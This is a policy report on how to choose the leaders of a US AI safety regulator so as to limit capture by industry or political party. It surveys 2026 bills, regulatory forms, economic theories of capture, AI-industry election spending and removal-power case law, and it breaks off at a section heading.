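# Choosing the leaders of an AI safety regulator: limiting control by industry and by party

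## What an AI safety regulator is and who would choose its leaders

An AI safety regulator is a body with legal power to make AI companies guard against serious harm from their models. It is mainly concerned with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Lawmakers who have tried to define this harm have set a high threshold. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft bill on "catastrophic risk". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined this as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, by helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully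 without meaningful human oversight.

The United States had no federal AI safety regulator in December 2026. Congress has passed no law that broadly governs how companies build or use AI, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) noted in October, though California and some other states have passed narrower ones. A small group of people would run any federal regulator, and whoever picked them would gain influence over what it does. The worry is regulatory capture, which is the lasting steering of a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards the firms it regulates or another narrow group, such as a political party.

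### What the regulator would do

Three bills in circulation give a fair idea of an AI safety regulator's job. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

The regulator would write safety standards. SAFE would require models to meet them, while FRONTIER contains no binding federal standards of that sort. The regulator would also test models or rely on outsiders to do so. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, while FRONTIER and MONITOR leave testing to independent verification organisations. The regulator could also stop a release. MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licence, and SAFE would let the Commerce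 Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. SAFE would also give officials more control over companies' plans than the other bills would, by letting them cap how fast a developer's models gain capability and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research.

Finally, the regulator would punish breaches. The June draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

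The federal bodies that now work on AI safety have none of these powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the companies take part voluntarily. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly publishes guidance that companies are free to ignore. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* counts this flexibility as an advantage over prescriptive rules. Advisory bodies such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology are even further removed from the companies, because they only advise the president. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept the voluntary approach. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and the order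 expressly rules out treating this as a licensing scheme, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Even without a regulator, officials can stop a model, at least for a while. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, adds that both companies thought the measures excessive. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing as a formal version of what the administration already does.

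The choice of leaders matters more when an agency can issue binding orders. A developer can decline an invitation from CAISI but not an order from a regulator, so it has much more to gain from a sympathetic person leading the regulator. A president who wants a release sped up or delayed would also have much more to gain.

### How the president and the Senate fill a commission

Congress has put many US regulators under a commission, a group of commissioners (often five) who vote on rules and enforcement. Examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The president and Senate fill the seats on all three in much the same way.

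When a seat opens, the president nominates someone to fill it. The Senate Banking Committee considers nominees to the SEC, and the Commerce Committee considers nominees to the FTC and FCC. The committee questions the nominee at a hearing and votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate, which confirms or rejects the nominee by simple majority. The president also chooses the chair from among the sitting commissioners. That choice needs no further vote, although the chair directs the staff and largely controls what comes up for decision.

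Congress usually adds a party cap, a legal limit on how many commissioners may belong to one political party. With five seats the limit is normally three, and by custom the president takes suggestions for the other two from the other party's Senate leader. Commissioners also serve staggered terms, which end in different years. At the SEC one five-year term ends each June, so a new president inherits commissioners whom a predecessor chose and, without early resignations, would need about three years to appoint a majority.

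Staggered terms don't protect commissioners if the president can dismiss them all. Congress has therefore often paired these terms with for-cause protection, which lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. The alternative is at-will removal, the power to dismiss an official without giving a reason. *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court case over the firing of an FTC commissioner, concerns how far Congress may restrict the president's removal power.

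All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department rather than set up a commission outside the executive departments. The president nominates the Commerce Secretary, the Senate confirms the choice, and the president can dismiss the Secretary at will. A cap on how many leaders can come from one party would have no effect there, because one person holds the final power. The same is true of bills that choose other departments. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review models before release, for 30 days with a possible 30 more.

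Calls for a separate agency come mainly from the left. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It also lists a framework from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed that includes an independent AI safety agency.

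### How a self-regulatory organisation fills its board

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency, which approves the rules. The brokerage industry funds its SRO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

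Member firms elect some of the governors on FINRA's board, and the board appoints most of the others from names put forward by a nominating committee, a group that screens applicants and gives the appointing authority a shortlist. Governors with material ties to the regulated firms are called industry governors, and those without such ties are called public governors. FINRA's by-laws set the balance between the two. The president and the Senate do not choose the board, but the government has indirect control because the SEC must approve changes to FINRA's rules and the president nominates the SEC's commissioners. Anyone who wanted to control an SRO could therefore try to influence its board or the agency that oversees it.

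The Trump administration has looked at this model for AI. In July 2026 Bloomberg described a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC much as FINRA does. Bloomberg's sources said it would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. It was still unclear how the regulator would be funded and what the SEC would do to oversee AI companies.

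The plan resembled one that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published the same week. Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts to review models, inside a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his recommendations. The definition of "independent" matters a great deal, because few people understand frontier models well without having worked for, advised or taken money from a frontier developer. Someone would have to decide which experts qualify.

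Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, is more sceptical of the financial precedent, arguing that an SRO can do a narrow job in AI governance but that public oversight has to lead. The administration has since moved the other way. In an October interview with Axios, covered in Arabic by El Balad (*وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*), Bessent called on AI companies to regulate themselves and put the responsibility on those who run the laboratories. That is much weaker than regulation by FINRA, whose rules bind its members by law.

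### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has a voluntary agreement instead of a regulator. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

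Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. No outside official has a say in choosing the auditor or the committee.

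In a social media post on 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). He also named as members the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson; the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor; and a senior Pentagon technology official, Emil Michael. The Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief in July but had no vote on his AI role, which has no party cap or fixed term. The Force coordinates the government's dealings with companies, consumers and other groups, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's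 group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Congress would have to grant any power to license models or fine developers for unsafe ones.

Clayton's career illustrates the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates. He spent more than two decades at a corporate law firm, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and then chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), an AFP report, calls his SEC record largely pro-business, though his official biography credits the agency with more than 2,300 enforcement actions in those years. A career history alone is not enough to tell whether such moves influence a regulator's decisions. Legislators who suspect that they do often impose a cooling-off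 period, during which officials may not work or lobby for regulated firms after leaving office. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, so he avoids one kind of conflict of interest but depends more on other people's expertise.

### The Jayapal charter framework

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, would take part of the decision away from appointed officials. Her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October as a framework and not yet a bill, copies the way the government licenses national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Every charter would need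 reapproval after ten years.

Under the bill, companies would have to prove high-risk systems safe in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. For the worst conduct, a company could lose its charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* compares to a corporate death penalty. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, has endorsed the framework.

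Jayapal would also bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. At an event on 1 December, she confirmed that Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is headquartered in her district, would have to divest one or the other (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). She has not defined "AI company", so it is unclear how many firms would need a charter.

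For the largest developers, this would shift the target of influence from a few commissioners to the 535 voting members of Congress, who routinely raise campaign money and deal with lobbyists. Capturing a majority of them is harder than capturing three of five commissioners, but a company would only have to do it once every ten years. The Charter Authority raises a more familiar problem, because charter fees would fund it and its budget would therefore depend on the firms it oversees, as FINRA's does. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. This is an unusual way to bring in party balance, since state voters elect most of those officials and the president appoints none of them. Broadband Breakfast describes the Authority's funding and advisers but gives no method for choosing its heads.

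### The Congress that takes office in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least a 259–173 margin in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Trump remains president and has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Passing a new law would therefore be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats are 11 senators and 31 representatives short of overriding one. SAFE is the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with a Republican co-sponsor, Maloy.

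Because confirmations need only a simple majority, Senate Democrats could reject Trump's nominees without Republican help if Congress did create a regulator. Trump could decline to nominate anyone they liked, so neither side could fill a seat alone before January 2029. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, and even a law passed in January 2027 would not come fully into force until the summer of 2028, during a presidential campaign.

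Democrats have not settled on a bill or on who should write it. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a similar House panel to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would make her 7 October framework important. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the framework has NIST write the standards and calls for government testing and independent audits.

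Frontier AI developers are promoting their own proposals for regulation. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline under which the government could block unsafe models and independent evaluators would work inside the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei is asking for rules that would bind his own company, which counts in his favour. But he would also be among the first people they governed, and a regulator's staff would find his draft hard to ignore.

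### The order of the choices

Anyone drafting appointment rules for an AI safety regulator has to start with who might try to capture it and how, because a rule that keeps industry out does not stop a president from appointing loyalists. The next decisions are the regulator's legal form (a commission, an office in a department or an SRO) and who can dismiss its leaders. The number of seats, party limits and terms can sensibly be set only after that, since a party cap is no use in an office with a single head. The drafter must then decide who draws up the shortlist and how many seats, if any, industry may hold. Conflict-of-interest checks on candidates come next, followed by rules on the jobs they may hold before and after office. The last step is to test the finished design against plausible attempts to take control of the regulator, because rules that look sound individually can still leave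 gaps when combined.

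## Identify who might capture the regulator, and how

Economists have tried for half a century to explain why agencies sometimes serve the firms they regulate. Their theories help identify what a company or a party would want from the leaders of an AI safety regulator, and what it would have to offer them.

### Why a few firms can beat millions of voters

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Readers have linked him with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

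Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from the state: a subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because newcomers would otherwise share whatever the state gave. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

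Voters put up with this because the gains go to a few firms and the costs are spread across everyone else. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group of producers can more easily organise lobbying, campaign money and later jobs for officials. Suppose a lax AI rule saves each of five developers $100 million a year and costs each of 250 million adults $4 in added risk. The public loses $1 billion and the developers gain $500 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will attend a hearing to save $4.

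Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. But limits were also looser in states with better roads, which could reflect an ordinary concern for protecting public highways. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. A later critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of Stigler's faults.

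Sam Peltzman put forward a less absolute version in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator wants political support and has to get it from several groups at once. Peltzman wrote her support as M(p, π), where p is the price consumers pay and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. She does best at the price where

M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

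The left side is the support she gains from firms when a slightly higher price adds to their profit, and the right side is the support she loses from consumers. Since consumers always resent a higher price, she never raises it to the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

For AI, the laxity of the safety rules can take the place of the price in Peltzman's model. The balance then shifts whenever the public starts paying attention, as it did in 2026. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A commissioner who cared about political support would lean towards stricter rules in a year like that and could move back towards laxer ones once the headlines stopped.

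### When a regulator holds firm

Neither theory explains how an agency can favour a firm without the politicians who oversee it noticing. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, offers an explanation. In its model, a firm knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress sees only what the agency reports. If the agency hides the fact that the firm's costs are low, Congress lets the firm earn too much, and the firm can share some of the extra profit with the agency. The firm has a reason to do this only when the agency has information it can hide from Congress.

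An AI safety regulator's secret would more likely be a test result than a cost. The model reduces to one condition, under which the regulator holds firm:

S > k × G

S is her stake in doing the job, which includes her reputation, her career and the penalty she risks if someone finds out. G is the firm's gain from her silence, and k is the share of that gain the firm can pass on to her. This share is usually small, because bribery is a crime and legal rewards, such as a well-paid job some years later, are a clumsy way to pay her.

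Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives real help to someone building a weapon, and that reporting this would delay the release. The figures below are invented, and nobody can measure S or k precisely, but they show how the condition works.

| Case | Firm's gain from silence (G) | Share that reaches her (k) | k × G | Her stake (S) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | $400 million | 0.5% | $2 million | $3 million | She reports |
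| More valuable model | $1 billion | 0.5% | $5 million | $3 million | She keeps quiet |
| More valuable model, strict limits on later jobs | $1 billion | 0.2% | $2 million | $3 million | She reports |
| More valuable model, second team likely to find the same result | $200 million | 0.5% | $1 million | $3 million | She reports |

In the last case her silence has only a one in five chance of keeping the result hidden, so it is worth a fifth as much to the firm. The same official gives in when the model is worth more. So a safeguard that works when Congress sets up the regulator can fail a few years later if models have become more valuable, without anyone relaxing it.

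S and k can depend on who is chosen. S is higher for someone whose standing depends on people outside the industry. k is probably higher for a candidate with close friends at a developer, because those friends can hint at a future job without putting anything in writing. The condition also applies to the staff who run the tests, and the leaders decide how much those staff stand to gain or lose by speaking up.

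### What counts as proof of capture

A regulator can have good reasons for a decision that a company likes. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore set a stricter test than Stigler's. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The accuser also has to show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

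Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public still benefits from it. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms loosen the rules, whereas in Stigler's account firms mostly used the rules to keep rivals out.

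The test is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts for the proper goals of regulation and got 14 different answers (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts differed on other goals such as innovation and privacy. A regulator that delayed a useful medical model for six months could look captured to someone who put innovation first and careful to someone who put safety first.

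### Who would want control of the appointments

Four groups have both a reason to influence an AI safety regulator and a way to do it through the choice of its leaders.

Frontier developers as a group would like light rules, slow enforcement and no surprise delays to a release. They could get these without having an ally in every seat. They could persuade the White House that only people who have built large models are qualified, which would narrow the field to their own current and former employees. They could also lobby senators to delay stricter nominees, and would lose little if the seat then stayed empty. But the companies agree only on some questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have clashed over safety law, as Truthout observes, while both want many more data centres.

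A single dominant developer might accept strict rules if they matched what it already did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would save them money and force competitors to meet the same standard. The most important appointment for such a company is the official who chooses the safety tests. Someone who spent years designing that company's tests might sincerely pick the methods she knows best, and every rival would then have to rebuild its own tests. Rivals have good reason to complain, but their complaints become a weaker check if one company pulls far ahead.

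A president or party may want to reward friends and punish critics. Power over releases would help, since a president could have a licence withheld from a company whose chief executive had criticised him. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers only industry, so it leaves this case out. Without paying anyone, a president could name loyalists, leave the other party's seats vacant and pick a chair who keeps awkward cases off the agenda. If he can dismiss a commissioner for reporting what she found, she could lose her job by doing it properly, and S may fall below zero. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, lists biased enforcement among the hidden costs of legislating early on a new technology.

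A faction of like-minded experts could take over the regulator without rewarding or threatening anyone. AI safety is a small field, and many of its specialists have worked together. If they advise on who is qualified, they will tend to recommend people who think as they do. The commission could end up with members who expect catastrophe and refuse most releases, or with members who think such fears are naive. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described company executives who say that only "the builders" really understand AI, and that the builders see no cause for worry. The reward condition can't be used to detect this kind of capture, because the faction can get the decisions it wants even when k is zero. Financial disclosure won't always reveal it either.

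### What AI policy experts have observed

Wei and colleagues give the most detailed account of how companies influence AI policy. In January and February 2024 the lead author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most of the interviews were in the United States, with three in the EU and one in the UK. The lead author showed interviewees a table of ways in which firms influence officials, asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time and then asked for examples. Two members of the team sorted the answers independently and agreed closely.

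| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Possible effect on appointments (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the debate, for example as a race with China | 15 | Decides what a qualified leader looks like |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings and dinners, work through trade associations | 13 | Promotes or blocks particular nominees |
| Academic capture | Fund university research and supply computing power | 10 | Shapes the pool of outside experts |
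| Information management | Withhold facts about models or release flattering ones | 9 | Makes insiders look indispensable |
| Status | Trade on technical and social prestige | 7 | Makes company figures look like the natural choice |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content, co-host events | 7 | Raises or damages a candidate's reputation |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money and speaking invitations | 4 | Wins over senators who vote on nominees |

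Only one interviewee raised procedural obstruction, and one raised information overload, in which firms send officials more material than they can assess. Some interviewees did not yet see the revolving door as a major issue, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to enforce. One, who compared the AI industry with the young nuclear industry of the 1950s, thought moves between government and industry especially likely because AI policy has few credible leaders who have no ties to the companies and would not look for work there after government.

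Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. Most feared weak rules or none at all. None thought companies were then trying to influence policy through the structure of regulatory bodies, which would include appointments. This is only weakly reassuring, because there was no AI regulator at the time.

The researchers also did not choose interviewees at random, and they contacted nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. The counts therefore show what informed outsiders had noticed in early 2024, not how well any mechanism works. Lobbying records also suggest that industry's effort to influence policy is large. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists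 who worked on AI in 2023.

Written comments on proposed rules look like a less promising way for companies to capture a regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, although earlier researchers had warned that companies could gain control through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. A citation count is a crude measure, since one unpublished test result from a company could matter more than fifty references. Trade associations, which usually speak for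 the same companies, also cited far more legal and government sources than the companies themselves.

If companies rely less on the public record, their private contacts with officials matter more, and so does the choice of those officials. The House Democrats' commission on AI shows how hard such influence is to prove. Minority leader Hakeem Jeffries set it up in December 2025 with five members, and a Truthout review of campaign records found that all five had received outsized support from AI-linked groups, executives or investors. Some of the support came after the appointments, which complicates the accusation. One AI-funded network endorsed co-chair Josh Gottheimer in April 2026, and another spent $1.6 million to help co-chair Valerie Foushee win a March primary. A watchdog quoted in the article had criticised the members from the start for their long record of deference to Silicon Valley.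 If the watchdog is right, Jeffries picked people the industry already liked, and nobody had to pay them to change their minds. Yet Gottheimer and another member, Ted Lieu, went on to sponsor the mandatory review and kill switch bills, which are not what the industry wanted.

### What the AI industry spent on the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of political groups spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit, and Public First says it spent over $63 million. Anthropic has given $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Truthout.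 *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections.

The most expensive race was the June Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of Public First's spending in support of him range from $12 million (Truthout) to $15 million (NDTV Profit). Using Federal Election Commission records, Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

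Bores lost, but by NDTV Profit's figures the AI money on his side was nearly double the money against him, so his defeat doesn't show that Leading the Future can buy a result. It may still have frightened other legislators, who could see that writing an AI law had made him a target. The fight also hurt the industry. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he withdrew the second donation after OpenAI employees protested. According to Sledge, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the campaign finance observers he interviewed attributed this to public hostility.

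Win rates are a poor guide to influence here. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, but many of them had safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money did more there to build name recognition and shape candidates' approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Senate defeat of Darline Graham, the South Carolina Republican named in the title, was one of the network's costliest failures.

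The House has no vote on a president's nominees, but the House races gave donors a possible say over the law that would create a regulator, including its appointment rules. Donors who wanted to influence the choice of commissioners would do better to back senators, particularly those on the committee that holds the hearings. NDTV Profit notes that stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Stopping a nominee is easier still, because a committee chair can decline to schedule a hearing.

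Spending by individuals makes industry influence hard to separate from party influence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, several times as much as the two AI networks together. If a president appointed a candidate favoured by donors like these, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the appointment served the industry, the president's party or both.

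### Whether safety rules are themselves a product of capture

Some critics think the rules themselves are a form of capture. They argue that large developers welcome licences and mandatory tests because smaller rivals can't afford them. Dickinson argues that laws aimed at a particular technology tend to entrench the leading firms, and would rather leave AI to general law that courts apply case by case. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf also warns that companies could use safety regulation to enrich themselves, though he doesn't identify a rule that has been captured.

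Evidence from other industries gives this claim some support. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's later view that even useful safety rules can hurt competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market.

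The evidence from AI gives less support to the idea that big developers see safety rules mainly as a way to shut out rivals. If they did, they would be expected to pay for strict rules, but OpenAI's president and the investors behind Leading the Future paid to oppose them. Anthropic's money could reflect a search for advantage or conviction. According to Truthout, the company backed a California safety law only after helping to weaken some of the law's key safeguards, which looks more like corrosive capture than a plan to raise barriers. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said companies had no reason to build such barriers because they had yet to turn their models into successful products, an argument that has become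 much weaker since 2024.

Stigler's own evidence also includes a case in which regulation favored small firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners a quota worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Congress could similarly favor small AI developers by exempting them from regulation.

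Even so, a rule that starts out fair can become a barrier. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that as the technology improves, a fixed threshold for the "frontier" covers more and more models, eventually including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Commissioners would probably have to keep updating the threshold, and those close to the largest developers would have reason to leave it unchanged. Ball would avoid a central regulator and let government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, who would join voluntarily in return for protection from some lawsuits. His plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but private overseers can be captured too, and developers could start by choosing a lenient certifier. They would also have reason to influence the officials who authorise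 the certifiers.

The opposite complaint is that companies allege capture to stop any rule at all. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests. One of their examples is the evidence Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm, gave to a House of Lords committee in 2023. The firm's founders later became major funders of Leading the Future. Wei and colleagues also cite the sociologist Laura Adler's study of how talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire trade.

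A self-interested critic can still be right, so Carpenter and Moss's test is more useful than asking about motive. The accusation currently fails that test, because Congress has not yet passed a federal AI safety rule that anyone could have distorted. Critics who want no regulator at all would also have to show that capture was likely to be strong, meaning that it would leave the public worse off than if nobody regulated AI. Drug approval and bank regulation do not show this, because their rules favour large firms but may still do more good than harm, which is weak capture at most.

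## Choose the legal form and settle who can dismiss its leaders

Until June 2026, Congress could have put an AI safety regulator under commissioners whom the president could not dismiss for reporting an unwelcome test result. The Supreme Court has since ruled this out for almost any federal body that writes and enforces binding rules. Drafters can still choose among several legal forms, which differ mainly in who can remove the regulator's leaders and therefore whom those leaders have to worry about displeasing.

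### The protection Congress relied on for 90 years

The old rule came from a dispute over William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who joined the FTC as a commissioner in 1925 and often attacked the agency in the press. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to his New Deal and asked Humphrey to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt dismissed him without giving a reason, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

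The executor's claim conflicted with *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court had ruled that President Woodrow Wilson was free to dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices unanimously held that *Myers* did not cover FTC commissioners. They reasoned that a postmaster did purely executive work, whereas the FTC wrote reports for Congress, advised courts on antitrust remedies and decided what counted as an unfair method of competition, which the Court called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work. The Court concluded that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss a commissioner, since a commissioner exercised no part of the president's executive power.

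Courts at first applied the decision broadly to multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Within weeks of the decision, the House cited it in adding for-cause protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board.

Later rulings narrowed the rule. In 2010 the Court rejected two layers of protection from dismissal, under which protected SEC commissioners supervised protected members of an accounting oversight board. In 2020 it rejected protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That ruled out an AI regulator led by one protected administrator, but a commission still looked safe. The main opinion in the 2020 case suggested that Congress could fix the problem by making the bureau a multimember body.

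### How *Trump v. Slaughter* ended it

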